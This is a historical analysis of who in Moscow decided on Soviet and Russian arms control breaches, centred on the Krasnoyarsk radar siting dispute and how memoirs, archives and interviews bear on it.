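# Who decided on Soviet and Russian arms control violations: the evidence from inside and outside Moscow

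## Moscow's institutions, the treaties and the rival explanations

The Soviet Union signed a long series of arms control agreements between the early 1960s and its collapse in 1991, and Russia took over its obligations. The Soviet Union broke several of these agreements, and NATO governments accuse Russia of breaking more. The Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. Soviet institutes, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, developed biological weapons after their government had renounced them. Soviet and Russian leaders eventually admitted the radar and the biological programme. The Soviet armed forces also tried to keep tanks and guns out of the count under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). NATO says Russia tested and fielded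 the 9M729, a type of cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had banned. Russia denies that the missile broke the treaty.

Who decided on these breaches is much less clear than what happened. A leader can order a violation to gain an advantage, a ministry can continue a project it began before the treaty, or a general can hide awkward facts from the diplomats who have to answer for them. Other governments need to know which of these happened, because a protest to a leader stops a programme only if the leader controls it, and a leader's denial is weak evidence of compliance if his subordinates have misled him. The parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem, because governments would sign it but their agencies and firms would have to comply with it.

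### The bodies behind a weapons programme

On paper, the Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party and through it the state, held the highest authority. The Defence Council, a state body under the Party's General Secretary, had the formal right to judge defence questions. The Party's Central Committee and the government's Council of Ministers jointly approved large programmes. The Defence Ministry ordered weapons, and the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, worked out how to fight with them. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) coordinated the ministries that made the weapons, each of which ran its own design bureaus and factories. The Ministry of General Machine Building made missiles and spacecraft, while the Ministry of Radio Industry made missile defences and early-warning systems.

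Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, gave a much less orderly picture. A former American defence analyst, he drew on interviews with retired Soviet marshals, designers and Party officials, and on their memoirs, which described a leadership that had largely stopped leading. The health of Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary from 1964 to 1982, was failing by the mid-1970s. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later Chief of the General Staff, remembered Politburo sessions at which mostly senile men approved ready-made solutions without going into their substance. In foreign and defence policy, power passed to the men who brought those solutions: Dmitry Ustinov, who had run the arms industry for the Party and became defence minister in 1976; Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister; and Yuri Andropov, the chairman of the KGB, the state security service. The full Politburo rarely changed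 what they recommended.

The Defence Council met about three times a year, and several of the interviewees thought that it, too, merely approved what others had decided. Boris Strogonov, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department, said that a separate commission, which Brezhnev chaired with Ustinov as his deputy, decided on missiles and that the Council never amended its decisions. The ministers of the defence industries and the chief designers sat on that commission, so largely the same people requested and approved the missiles.

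Much of the daily power lay one level down. The VPK did the preliminary studies, prepared the decisions the Council of Ministers would issue, and worked out what each factory would build and in what quantity. The Central Committee's defence department supervised the industry for the Party and, according to Vitaly Katayev, a missile engineer who became its deputy head, had the largest say in procurement. When Katayev brought his chiefs evidence of waste, they told him not to concern himself with it. The General Staff appears weaker in these interviews than most American analysts had supposed. Until 1976 one of its directorates recommended which weapons to order, and the General Staff divided money among the services accordingly. With Ustinov's approval, the directorate then moved to the Defence Ministry proper, and the VPK began to receive funds directly. Hines reports that the VPK and the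 General Staff quarrelled constantly and that the VPK nearly always won.

Documents support part of this. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, uses Katayev's own papers to trace the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. In Podvig's reconstruction, the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration spacecraft for a laser weapon in the summer of 1984, and the government approved the new direction at the end of that year. In July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two much larger packages, one of ground-based missile defences and one of space weapons. Industry had assembled both, mostly from existing projects. An expert commission that the VPK itself had appointed thought prototypes of beam weapons unlikely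 before about 2000, but this did not delay the packages.

Podvig adds that political and military leaders' worries about the destabilising effect of new defences played essentially no role, because the industry's decision process did not normally consider such effects. He is writing about strategic stability, not treaty law, but it is hard to see when anyone in such a process would have asked about a treaty. However, the July 1985 decision funded research and development without committing anyone to deployment, so the leadership had kept that choice for itself.

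Leaders could also overrule people. Georgy Kornienko, Gromyko's deputy, credited the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh with stopping plans for a large Soviet missile defence, because Brezhnev believed whatever Keldysh said. In the 1970s the General Staff accepted studies which found that tactical nuclear weapons had little military use, and sent the studies to the Central Committee. The Committee rejected them and ordered the modernisation of those weapons to go ahead. So the interviews don't prove that nobody at the top decided anything.

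There are other reasons for caution. Hines also led a parallel version of the study for the Pentagon, based on the same interviews. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the Pentagon version, was not persuaded by the argument about industry's role. Katayev helped Hines work out which officials had mattered and arranged some of the interviews, so the witnesses are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Several were generals with an old grudge against Ustinov. However, Katayev and Strogonov came from the defence department themselves, and people defending their own office do not usually describe its excesses, as they did. Industry's power over the number and variety of Soviet missiles seems well supported for the Brezhnev years, but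 the interviews on procurement do not show whether that power extended to breaking treaties.

### The Big Five and what diplomats knew

Arms control had its own committee. Aleksandr Savel'yev and General Nikolai Detinov, who both took part in the work, date it to 1969. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), in *The Big Five*, distinguish between the Politburo commission that supervised the negotiations, the Big Five, and its interagency working group, the Five. Hines puts the commission's beginning in the early 1970s, but participants are probably the better authority on the date. (His interviewees also used the Russian word for "the five" for the handful of leaders who settled defence questions in general, which invites confusion, since nearly the same men sat on both.)

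In the early 1970s the commission consisted of Ustinov, Gromyko, Andropov, Keldysh, the VPK chairman Leonid Smirnov and the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko. Ustinov chaired the commission, which supervised the arms limitation talks, while also answering to the Party for weapons output as the Central Committee secretary in charge of the defence industry. From 1976 he was defence minister as well. Any objection that a project conflicted with a treaty would have had to go through him, and he had perhaps the most to lose from it.

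The working group wrote the drafts. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), the finding aid to Katayev's archive at the Hoover Institution in California, lists the group's five parts: the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the VPK, and the Central Committee through its defence and foreign relations departments. Thirty to forty people came to its meetings. The kinds of paper in the archive suggest that officials first drafted positions and background notes, the heads of their institutions then signed a recommendation, the leadership adopted it as a resolution, and the delegation or the foreign minister received directives for the next round of talks. In July 1991, for example, six men, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the KGB chairman, signed the recommendations to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, for his coming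 summit with the American president. Such a paper is good evidence of what the institutions agreed to say abroad, but it may not include everything that each of them knew.

A conference in Georgia in May 1994, where former officials of both countries discussed the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, showed how large that gap could be. In the transcript prepared by Savranskaya and Welch (1994), *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for 24 years, told the Americans that he had never known what Soviet military doctrine was. The Foreign Ministry had learned what it knew about nuclear war from American sources. In the negotiations, the Soviet side waited for the Americans to put forward figures, even for Soviet weapons, and then agreed or haggled. When a Soviet general called a provision very important, Dobrynin could not tell whether it was,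 and he guessed that Gromyko could not either. Gromyko normally spoke without notes, but on technical points he read from a paper.

Dobrynin also recalled using the NATO name Backfire for a Soviet bomber in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know what to call it in Russian. He once asked Gromyko whether the negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were negotiating about, but this proved impossible. Kornienko, who belonged to the working group, knew somewhat more than his colleagues, though Dobrynin thought his knowledge was shaky too. Dobrynin believed that the KGB knew everything.

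His account calls for some skepticism, because he was explaining to former opponents why Soviet diplomacy had been so wooden, and ignorance was a convenient excuse. Another Soviet participant had just told the same conference that Moscow did take future weapons into account in its positions, and that the negotiators knew roughly when new systems would reach the testing stage. Both accounts could be true if the negotiators who knew this were the officers in the delegation. Dobrynin said that soldiers, diplomats and KGB men cooperated well abroad but not at home. He also left open whether the officers in the talks had withheld the full story or had not known it. A Soviet diplomat who denied a violation in the 1970s or early 1980s may therefore well have believed what he was saying. This is less likely for the later 1980s, when Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, won the ministry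 a larger role in security policy.

### After the Soviet collapse

The Politburo, the Central Committee departments and the Big Five disappeared with the Party in 1991, and the VPK and the old industrial ministries disappeared with the Soviet state. The General Staff, the Foreign Ministry and the design bureaus survived. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, created a Security Council in 1992, which could in principle have taken over the coordination.

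In *Who is in Charge?*, Podvig (2002) examined Vladimir Putin's first two years as president and found no formal mechanism for arms control. In 2000 the Defence Ministry and the General Staff fought over the future of the nuclear forces, with the Foreign Ministry almost completely shut out. Neither side considered how its plans would affect Russia's negotiating position. From 2001 the president made the decisions. During the talks on the Moscow Treaty, the short agreement on strategic warheads that Putin and George W. Bush concluded in May 2002, the Foreign Ministry worked on the wording but was not allowed to decide anything of substance or even deliver concessions. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, whom Podvig hardly counts as a representative of the uniformed military, delivered both important concessions in person. Less than two weeks before the summit, a senior officer on the Russian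 delegation still believed that the treaty would limit the American ability to put stored warheads back on missiles.

In that account, the military has no part in the decisions. Two decades later CNA (2024), a research organisation that advises the US government, also found nothing comparable to the Big Five, but it gave the military more weight. The president and his staff set the political line, partly through the Security Council, and the Foreign Ministry leads the delegations. The Main Operational Directorate of the General Staff has the real expertise on nuclear planning. CNA argues that the armed forces' influence depends on their relations with the civilians and on how far they can monopolise information and keep others out of the discussion.

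These two findings are compatible, because a president who makes every decision himself depends more on the people who tell him what a missile can do. The industry has also had a channel to Putin through the new Military-Industrial Commission, which he set up in 2006 and began chairing in 2014. But no one has interviewed the officials of the 2000s and 2010s as Hines interviewed those of the 1970s, and Russia has increased its restrictions on open sources, so claims about who decided what under Putin rest on much less evidence.

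### Four treaty rules

In Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to deploy early-warning radars in future except along the edge of its national territory and facing outward. A big radar deep inland could also help guide interceptor missiles, and because such radars take years to build, the negotiators wanted to deny both sides a head start on a nationwide defence. Compliance depends on the radar's location and orientation, whatever its builders intended.

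The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful uses. The same ban covers weapons to deliver them. The convention has no system of inspections.

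Under the INF Treaty the two sides gave up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and promised not to produce or flight-test any more. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, so one short test flight did not prove a missile legal. A missile banned on land could still be lawful on a ship or an aircraft.

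The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings on the equipment that NATO and the members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Every such item in the area counted towards the ceilings, apart from listed exceptions. The parties exchanged inventories and let inspectors check them.

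These differences affect what an official needed to know to recognise a breach. For the radar, he needed only a map and one sentence of the treaty. For a missile, he needed the design data. For a laboratory, he needed to know the purpose of the work, which the people in charge could hide even from colleagues working nearby. The argument that officials must have known is therefore much stronger in some cases than in others.

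### Four explanations

Most writing on these cases draws, knowingly or not, on the work of the American political scientist Graham Allison. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) uses three models to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The rational-actor model treats a government as one person who chooses the best means to his aims. The organisational-process model treats apparent choices as the output of large organisations following their routines. Allison's best-known example is that Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites as they did at home, with little camouflage, although the operation depended on secrecy. In the bureaucratic-politics model, officials bargain with one another, each from the position of his own office, and reach a result that perhaps none of them wanted.

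A slightly different division is more useful for treaty violations, because the law adds a question Allison did not need to ask, namely whether the people who acted knew they were breaking a promise.

| Explanation | What happened | Nearest model in Allison |
|---|---|---|
| Central decision | The top leadership chose the breach, knowing it was one, for a military or political gain | Rational actor |
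| Knowing tolerance | Senior officials approved a project despite a known treaty problem, usually to save money or time | Bureaucratic politics, with an element of cold calculation |
| Institutional momentum | Ministries, services and design bureaus carried a programme forward with no new leadership decision to break the treaty | Organisational process |
| Concealment from superiors | An agency withheld or falsified information that leaders or diplomats needed to judge compliance | None exactly; it draws on both organisational process and bureaucratic politics |

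The boundaries between these explanations are less clear than they look in a table. Central decision and knowing tolerance both require knowledge of the breach, but they differ in whether the breach was the aim or an accepted consequence. A leader who wants a banned weapon because the ban means the other side will not have it has made a central decision. One who wants something lawful quickly, and disregards the treaty when someone mentions it, has tolerated a breach. Momentum begins to turn into tolerance as soon as a responsible official notices the conflict and does nothing.

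Subordinates may also conceal a violation because superiors who suspect it have let them know they would rather not be told. This must have been a real temptation for superiors in a system as secretive as the Soviet one, and it leaves almost the same evidence as honest ignorance. Officials may also have sincerely read the treaty as allowing what they were doing. That may still be a breach in law, but it isn't a central decision in the sense used here, since nobody chose to violate the treaty.

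### Three stages and four questions

The explanation for how a violation began may not explain why it continued. In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans coastal-defence missiles with a range above 300 kilometres. A design bureau began developing such a missile under a five-year plan before the treaty was signed, and nobody tells it to change the design. The missile flies 340 kilometres. Institutional momentum explains this first stage. The second stage is knowing tolerance. A deputy minister reads the test report, but he and two colleagues let the work go on because shortening the range would cause a year's delay and leave a factory idle. The third stage is concealment from superiors, which begins when the other side complains. The ministry gives the country's own diplomats a data sheet that lists the range as 290 kilometres, and the foreign minister and the president believe it.

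If the president instead learns the true figure and orders the diplomats to stick to 290, the cover-up is a central decision, but the missile still came about without one. People arguing over Soviet behaviour often miss this distinction. They show that the leadership lied about a programme and conclude that the leadership had planned it.

To keep the stages apart, it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

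A signature on a decision could mean various things. In the summer of 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 to 60 officers, officials and designers near Yalta to choose between two rival missiles. According to Hines, the outcome was a compromise in which both went into production. Grechko tried to delay the decision by leaving his dacha through the back door when an official came to collect his signature, and he stayed away for several hours. His consent evidently mattered, but the document he was avoiding recorded the leaders' failure to choose. A decree on a radar or a missile may likewise show who consented to the project without showing that anyone thought about the treaty.

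Someone could know about the project without knowing that it conflicted with the treaty. An engineer could know every specification and have no idea what the treaty allowed, while Dobrynin's diplomats knew the treaty but not the specifications. The strongest evidence that someone knew of the conflict is a dated paper or a remembered conversation in which a person with the power to act is told that the project conflicts with the treaty.

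Katayev told Hines that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a missile plant, once asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov wondered what he would do with them, Makarov asked how he was to feed his workers. Ustinov took the missiles, though the army hardly needed them. The story suggests that not every Soviet weapon served a military plan. If a banned weapon made little military sense but kept a bureau in work, that is some evidence against a central decision, but not proof, because people often profit from things they did not arrange.

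Someone in Moscow could usually have stopped a violation. One obstinate minister could kill a programme, at least for some years. Grechko disbanded a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of land-based missiles, when it endorsed mobile missiles, and he halted work on one that was to travel by rail. Negotiators occasionally influenced hardware too. In the early 1980s the radio industry's minister resisted new devices to disguise naval radio signals, and the navy's allies prevailed only after the chief Soviet arms negotiator argued that the equipment would strengthen his hand. Stopping a project was harder than helping to start one, because the Foreign Ministry would first have had to learn of it and then get its objection past the Defence Ministry and the VPK, both of which sat on the same commission. If an official knew about a breach and had the power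 to stop it, his inaction is evidence that he tolerated it. If he had the power but did not know, the next step is to find out who should have told him.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Memoirs and interviews are often the only source on motive. The Pentagon version of Hines's study went further and claimed that the archival record can rarely show why someone took a decision. Burr and Savranskaya remark that historians might dispute some of this. That objection would be reasonable, because a minute that sets out the options and their drawbacks explains a good deal. Recollections also have weaknesses, since time distorts them and people remember selectively. Retired officials have grudges too, and many of the men they blame are dead. A witness's account is most useful when it embarrasses his own institution or mentions a meeting that a document can confirm.

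Party and government documents are most reliable on dates, names and wording. A minister who signed a memorandum that mentions a treaty problem had notice of the problem from that day, even if his memoirs say otherwise. Documents are poor evidence that an official did not know something, because a missing paper may be in another archive or officials may have settled the matter by telephone. Much of the evidence in the Soviet cases comes from the Katayev papers, which are copies and notes that one official kept. He was well placed to follow both the arms industry and the arms control working group, but he would not necessarily have seen what the General Staff or the KGB wrote for its own use.

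Scientists, officers and defectors who worked in a secret programme can describe its work, the cover story they had to tell and how they prepared for foreign visitors. They usually know much less about decisions made above them. A laboratory director may know only that his chief claimed to have the Kremlin's approval, and chiefs have reasons to claim that. Defectors also tell their stories first to foreign intelligence services, which have their own interests, so their accounts need to be checked against those of others from the same programme or documents from the period.

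Negotiating records show what each side asserted and when, but not whether a diplomat who gave a false answer knew it was false. They can prove that a government had received a complaint by a certain date, after which it could not easily claim that nobody had noticed the problem.

Outsiders use satellites, missile-test tracking and sometimes inspections to learn what hardware exists, where it is, roughly when work on it began and what it can do. This evidence can rule out explanations that do not fit the physical facts, but it is only indirect evidence of who made the decision. A cheap or hurried design suggests that someone was saving money or time. However, the same construction may fit several motives, and photographs do not show who had read the treaty.

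Official statements show what a government wanted others to believe. Changes in them are useful evidence, because a new version of the facts often means that a different institution has taken charge of the issue or that the old version has become impossible to defend. An admission is usually more credible than a denial because it harms the speaker's own interests. The harm is smaller when he can blame his predecessors or the military, as Soviet and Russian leaders who admitted old violations generally could.

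## Memoirs on the siting of the Krasnoyarsk radar

Soviet officers called the radar's site Yeniseysk, after a town on the river Yenisei, while Western governments named it after Krasnoyarsk, the regional capital further south. Two accounts by Soviet participants explain how the Defence Ministry chose a site in the middle of Siberia for a radar meant to detect missiles from the Pacific. One is by Colonel-General Yuri Votintsev, who from 1967 to 1986 commanded the missile and space defence troops that would have run the radar. The other is a passage in Savel'yev and Detinov's book on the Big Five. The two accounts agree on who won the dispute over the site, but they seem to disagree about whether anyone in Moscow foresaw the trouble.

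Votintsev first published his memoirs in a Russian military history journal in 1993. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Pozdeev, 2019), a volume for the centenary of his birth, reprints them alongside tributes from colleagues.

### The gap in the north-east

The first two Soviet warning radars entered service in 1970, at Olenegorsk in the Arctic north-west and at Skrunda in Latvia. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, they could detect missiles launched from American territory or from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas. Their main purpose, in his account, was probably to alert the missile defence around Moscow. By then the Soviet Union had begun work on four more radars, two of them far to the east, at Balkhash in Kazakhstan and at Mishelevka near Irkutsk.

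These stations did not yet form a system. Votintsev complains that rival bureaus had built the warning radars and Moscow's missile-defence radars with different coordinate systems and computers. The extra programming to make them exchange data took up about 30 per cent of the computers' memory and speed. He blames the Ministry of Radio Industry for letting its firms work independently.

In 1972 a team under the designer Vladislav Repin produced a draft design for an integrated early-warning network. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere, would detect missiles soon after launch. Conventional radars would then pick up the missiles as they approached and measure their paths more exactly. Podvig explains that the network was meant to let the leadership fire back before the attacking missiles landed. Under the draft, the conventional radars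 would also track satellites, which later helped people who wanted to describe the Yeniseysk radar as something other than an early-warning radar.

Moscow signed the ABM Treaty in the same year. On most frontiers, the treaty's rule that warning radars be sited near the border did little to constrain Soviet planners, since a radar there reaches furthest beyond the border anyway. Complying was harder in the north-east, because the border there is a long, cold and nearly empty coast.

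By January 1979 six sites were on duty, but the north-eastern approach was still open, and Votintsev's staff wanted one more station to cover it. They expected American submarines to patrol off the west coast of the United States, where their Trident missiles could reach any part of the Soviet Union. Votintsev says that events proved them right. Satellites could not yet fill the gap. The first satellite network monitored missile bases in the United States, according to Gavrilin (2008), *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* ("The Era of 'Classical' Missile and Space Defence"), a history by a veteran developer of these systems. Moscow decided only in 1985 to build a network that would also monitor the oceans. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) refers to closing the "final gap" in coverage, so American analysts saw the same gap.

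Podvig doubts that the gap was dangerous. The only American missiles that could have exploited it were the C-4s on Trident submarines in the Pacific, which could not destroy protected targets such as missile silos and so were an unlikely weapon for a disarming first strike. He was judging the network Russia inherited, and Soviet planners in the 1970s could not be sure what the next American missile would do. However, he also finds that the Soviet Union wanted to detect a massive attack in time to retaliate, and in practice never insisted on seeing every possible launch.

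If Podvig is right, Moscow could have gone without a radar in the north-east for some years and lost little. That makes it harder to believe that the leadership broke the treaty out of pressing military need, and harder to excuse the breach. In the end Moscow had to do without one, and Votintsev was still complaining about the gap in 1993.

### Norilsk or Yeniseysk

The station was to be a Daryal, a new and very large type of radar. Podvig gives its transmitter as 30 by 40 metres and its receiver as 80 by 80, up to a kilometre and a half apart. According to a later commander of the warning and missile-defence troops, their sites drew between 2 and 40 megawatts each, so any Daryal in the far north needed a large supply of electricity as well as a road or a port.

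The government ordered the first two Daryals in April 1975, at Pechora in the Russian north and Gabala in Azerbaijan. A plan of 1976–77 then proposed adding Daryal-type parts at four existing sites. Yeniseysk is not among the four that Podvig lists, but it was in the plan that the government approved in September 1979. Votintsev recalls discussing the site several times with Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became Chief of the General Staff in January 1977. He gives no dates, but the argument probably took place between the two plans.

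In Votintsev's account, the siting process began with a study by a research directorate at the Air Defence Forces' institute, under Major-General Sirotinin. The directorate modelled the radar's coverage and concluded that the station could stand near Norilsk or Yakutsk. Yakutsk did not have enough electricity. Norilsk, a mining city north of the Arctic Circle, was a better candidate because the management of its mining and metals combine guaranteed to help with the construction. But building materials and equipment would have had to come by a roundabout sea route, which raised the cost.

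The Ministry of Radio Industry had mentioned a third place in its draft, Yeniseysk, which lay roughly 3,000 kilometres from the sea border. Votintsev says his side rejected it at once because a radar there would grossly violate the ABM Treaty.

Votintsev was therefore astonished when Ogarkov rejected Norilsk and demanded that the station go to Yeniseysk and nowhere else. He knew Ogarkov well and thought him a cultivated and sensible man who could understand a problem thoroughly. Colonel-General Shestopalov, the deputy defence minister in charge of construction, backed Ogarkov. Votintsev does not explain Shestopalov's support, though his builders would presumably have had to work in the Arctic if Norilsk had been chosen.

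The air defence officers kept objecting. General Staff officers answered that the station could count as a satellite tracker, and to Votintsev's regret this argument prevailed. Ustinov then ended the discussion by announcing at a large meeting that anyone in the Air Defence Forces who objected to Yeniseysk again would lose his job.

Savel'yev and Detinov give a calmer account, which Michael Krepon, an American arms control scholar, quotes in *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. The post describes much internal debate and study, after which Ustinov and the General Staff had the decisive influence. Savel'yev and Detinov call the economic rationale "the determining factor" in the choice. Krepon adds that a permitted site such as Norilsk would have had brutal weather for builders and no infrastructure to support the work.

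The last point seems overstated, because Norilsk had some infrastructure and the managers of its large mining combine had offered it. Votintsev presents Norilsk as a workable site that his superiors did not want to pay for. He concedes that it would have cost more, though he gives no figure, and he agrees with Savel'yev and Detinov that a lawful site was available. In 1989 Shevardnadze likewise told the American secretary of state that convenience and cost had decided the matter.

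### A satellite tracker on paper

The statements that the two sides agreed alongside the treaty exempted large radars that tracked objects in space from its rule about location. The General Staff's officers based their argument on this exemption. They proposed to call the station OS-3, with "OS" standing for the Russian words for detecting satellites.

The name OS-3 continued an earlier series. In Gavrilin's outline of the network, the stations near Murmansk and Riga are RO-1 and RO-2, and those near Irkutsk and at Balkhash are OS-1 and OS-2. The two OS stations started as space-surveillance posts and later acquired warning radars. They set no legal precedent, because work on those radars began in 1967–68, before the treaty, and the rule covered only future deployments. But an officer who had spent years with OS-1 and OS-2 was used to stations that watched both satellites and missiles and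 were classed as space-surveillance stations, so he may have seen the name OS-3 as routine.

The satellite-tracking label was partly true. Podvig accepts that a Daryal at Yeniseysk would certainly have tracked satellites, as the 1972 draft had intended all the conventional radars to do. But it was the same type of radar as those at Pechora and Gabala, which Moscow was building openly for early warning, and he concludes that it had to count as a warning radar. Gavrilin's list supports this, since it gives Pechora and Gabala RO numbers. General Staff officers would have had to explain why the same type of radar was for early warning at Gabala but for satellite tracking at Yeniseysk.

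The label is also evidence that the officers knew about the treaty problem. They had no reason to reclassify a warning station at Yeniseysk unless they saw that its proper name caused a difficulty, and the obvious difficulty was the treaty. If they proposed the label during the argument over the site, as Votintsev says, the General Staff understood the problem before it chose the site.

On balance, Soviet officials seem more likely than not to have chosen the space-tracking label before construction began. In Votintsev's account, the label is the argument that defeated him, and people do not usually misremember the order of such events. Krepon's summary gives him some support, because it lists the cover story among the attractions of the inland site. Still, officials may have thought of the label only when the Americans protested, and Votintsev may have misremembered it as part of the original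 decision. Katayev's papers do not settle this. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, he wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) and that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans it was for space tracking, but this shows only what officials knew and said by then.

### The plan of September 1979

Podvig lists what the government's plan included: modernising the older radars, completing Pechora and Gabala, and building new Daryals at Balkhash, Mishelevka and Yeniseysk, and later at Skrunda and at Mukachevo in western Ukraine. The plan also provided for a series of smaller radars of another type to cover the sectors in between. Yeniseysk was the only new site among the five places that were to get new Daryals, but it was one item in a long programme, and a minister could have approved the plan without checking where the town was.

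Podvig's source here is a 2000 article by Gavrilin, a Russian military journalist, not the text of the decision. Gavrilin writes that the Defence Ministry ordered the three Daryals at Balkhash, Irkutsk and Krasnoyarsk "in the 1980s". That date probably reflects the interval between a government plan and the orders for individual stations, and Podvig confirms that work was under way at all three sites by 1983. Gavrilin is also less reliable on this part of the story. He mentions the breach of the treaty only as an American belief, and he says the three stations were nearing completion in the later 1980s, whereas Podvig found that none was ever finished.

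He is more useful on who placed the orders. A main directorate of the Defence Ministry ordered every warning and missile-defence system, and one of its sections wrote the specifications and the assignments for each site. Ustinov's ministry therefore both ordered the radar and settled the dispute over where to build it. The ministry's construction chief preferred the cheaper site, Ustinov imposed it, and the ministry's officers later had to deal with the consequences.

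This differs from the pattern that Hines found in missile procurement, where industry usually got its way. The Ministry of Radio Industry put Yeniseysk on the list, but it would have had a radar to build wherever the station went, and nobody describes it as fighting for the site. Votintsev blames his own chiefs for the siting. He had no reason to spare the ministry, which he blames a few lines earlier for delivering the Daryals five or six years late with unfinished software.

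### How far to believe the witnesses

Votintsev had personal knowledge of most of what he reports. His staff commissioned or at least used the study of possible sites, he took part in the arguments, and he describes Ogarkov's decision as an eyewitness would. He does not explicitly say that he heard Ustinov's threat himself, but he commanded the troops it was aimed at and is unlikely to have missed a large meeting on the subject.

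His account also has obvious weaknesses. He kept no diary, and he wrote after the Soviet government had admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down, when it was easy to remember having opposed it. His troops had lost the station they wanted, and he needed to explain why. He had also stayed in his post, and in 1984, while the radar was going up, the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours. His claim that he protested until the minister threatened him makes his later silence look better.

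But some of Votintsev's account is hard to explain as self-justification. In 1993 he could have blamed everything on Ustinov, who had been dead for nine years. Instead he begins with Ogarkov, whom he admired and who was still alive. He also admits that his preferred site was more expensive, which weakens his own case.

The air defence institute also shortlisted Yakutsk, which lies several hundred kilometres from the nearest sea, so a station there might have caused trouble with the Americans as well. Yet Votintsev says the site was rejected for lack of electricity. The treaty may therefore have mattered less to his staff at the start than he later remembered. They may have begun with coverage and power supply, and raised the treaty when Yeniseysk came up. Even in that case, they would have objected before the decision was made.

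Savel'yev and Detinov knew the arms control machinery from the inside, so they are good witnesses to how it worked, but they also had an interest in this account. If the Defence Minister and the General Staff chose the site for economic reasons, the officials who prepared Soviet positions for the talks bear little blame. Savel'yev and Detinov's claim that no one "could have imagined at the time" how serious the political complications would become is convenient for all the officials who were in Moscow in 1979.

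That claim can be reconciled with Votintsev's account, though the two seem to conflict at first. Votintsev says that officers recognised a violation. Savel'yev and Detinov, read carefully, say that nobody expected it to become such a serious political problem. An official could easily have known that the site broke the rule and assumed that the Americans would accept the satellite story or complain privately for a few years. But if Savel'yev and Detinov mean that nobody had noticed a treaty problem at all, Votintsev's testimony and the existence of the cover story are evidence against their claim.

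The two accounts are probably independent. Votintsev's memoirs came out two years before *The Big Five*, so its authors could have read them. But *The Big Five* emphasizes economics, while Votintsev emphasizes the treaty, and the passage Krepon quotes reads like the view from a committee rather than a retelling of Votintsev's quarrel. Podvig's account is a less independent check than it may seem, because he often cites Votintsev's articles and gives no source for his statement that Moscow hoped the space-tracking label would avoid a conflict with the treaty.

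The evidence is strongest on the choice between a lawful northern site and a cheaper inland one, and on the role of Ustinov and the General Staff in that choice. It is weaker on whether officers objected before construction that the inland site would violate the treaty. Only Votintsev says outright that they did and that Ustinov silenced them, although the satellite label is hard to explain otherwise.

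### Ustinov's decision or the leadership's

There is a good argument that this was a central decision. Ustinov was a full member of the Politburo, the chairman of the Big Five and one of the three men who largely made Soviet defence policy. He had also seen the warning system for himself. The officer who commanded the warning division recalls, in the volume that Pozdeev compiled, that Ustinov toured its command post in April 1976, shortly before he became defence minister, and told his hosts that the interior was unworthy of the task. Three months later builders arrived to improve it. If a man with this much power and interest in the subject forced the site through against a treaty objection, it seems pedantic to deny that the centre decided.

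The definition of a central decision, however, also depends on the purpose of the breach. Ustinov wanted a warning radar that covered the north-east, and the air defence institute's modelling indicated that a lawful radar at Norilsk would have done so. As far as either account shows, breaking the treaty gained him only a cheaper and easier building site. He would have had no evident reason to prefer Yeniseysk if Norilsk had cost the same.

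That would change if he had wanted something that only an inland radar could do, such as helping to guide interceptor missiles in a nationwide defence. Many of Reagan's supporters suspected this. Votintsev is an important witness against it because he commanded the missile-defence troops as well as the warning radars. If anyone had planned to use Yeniseysk to direct interceptors, his troops would have done it. He consistently treats the station as part of the warning network, and he tried to have it built elsewhere. He could have been hiding a secret purpose, but by 1993 the Soviet Union, whose leaders might have wanted it hidden, no longer existed.

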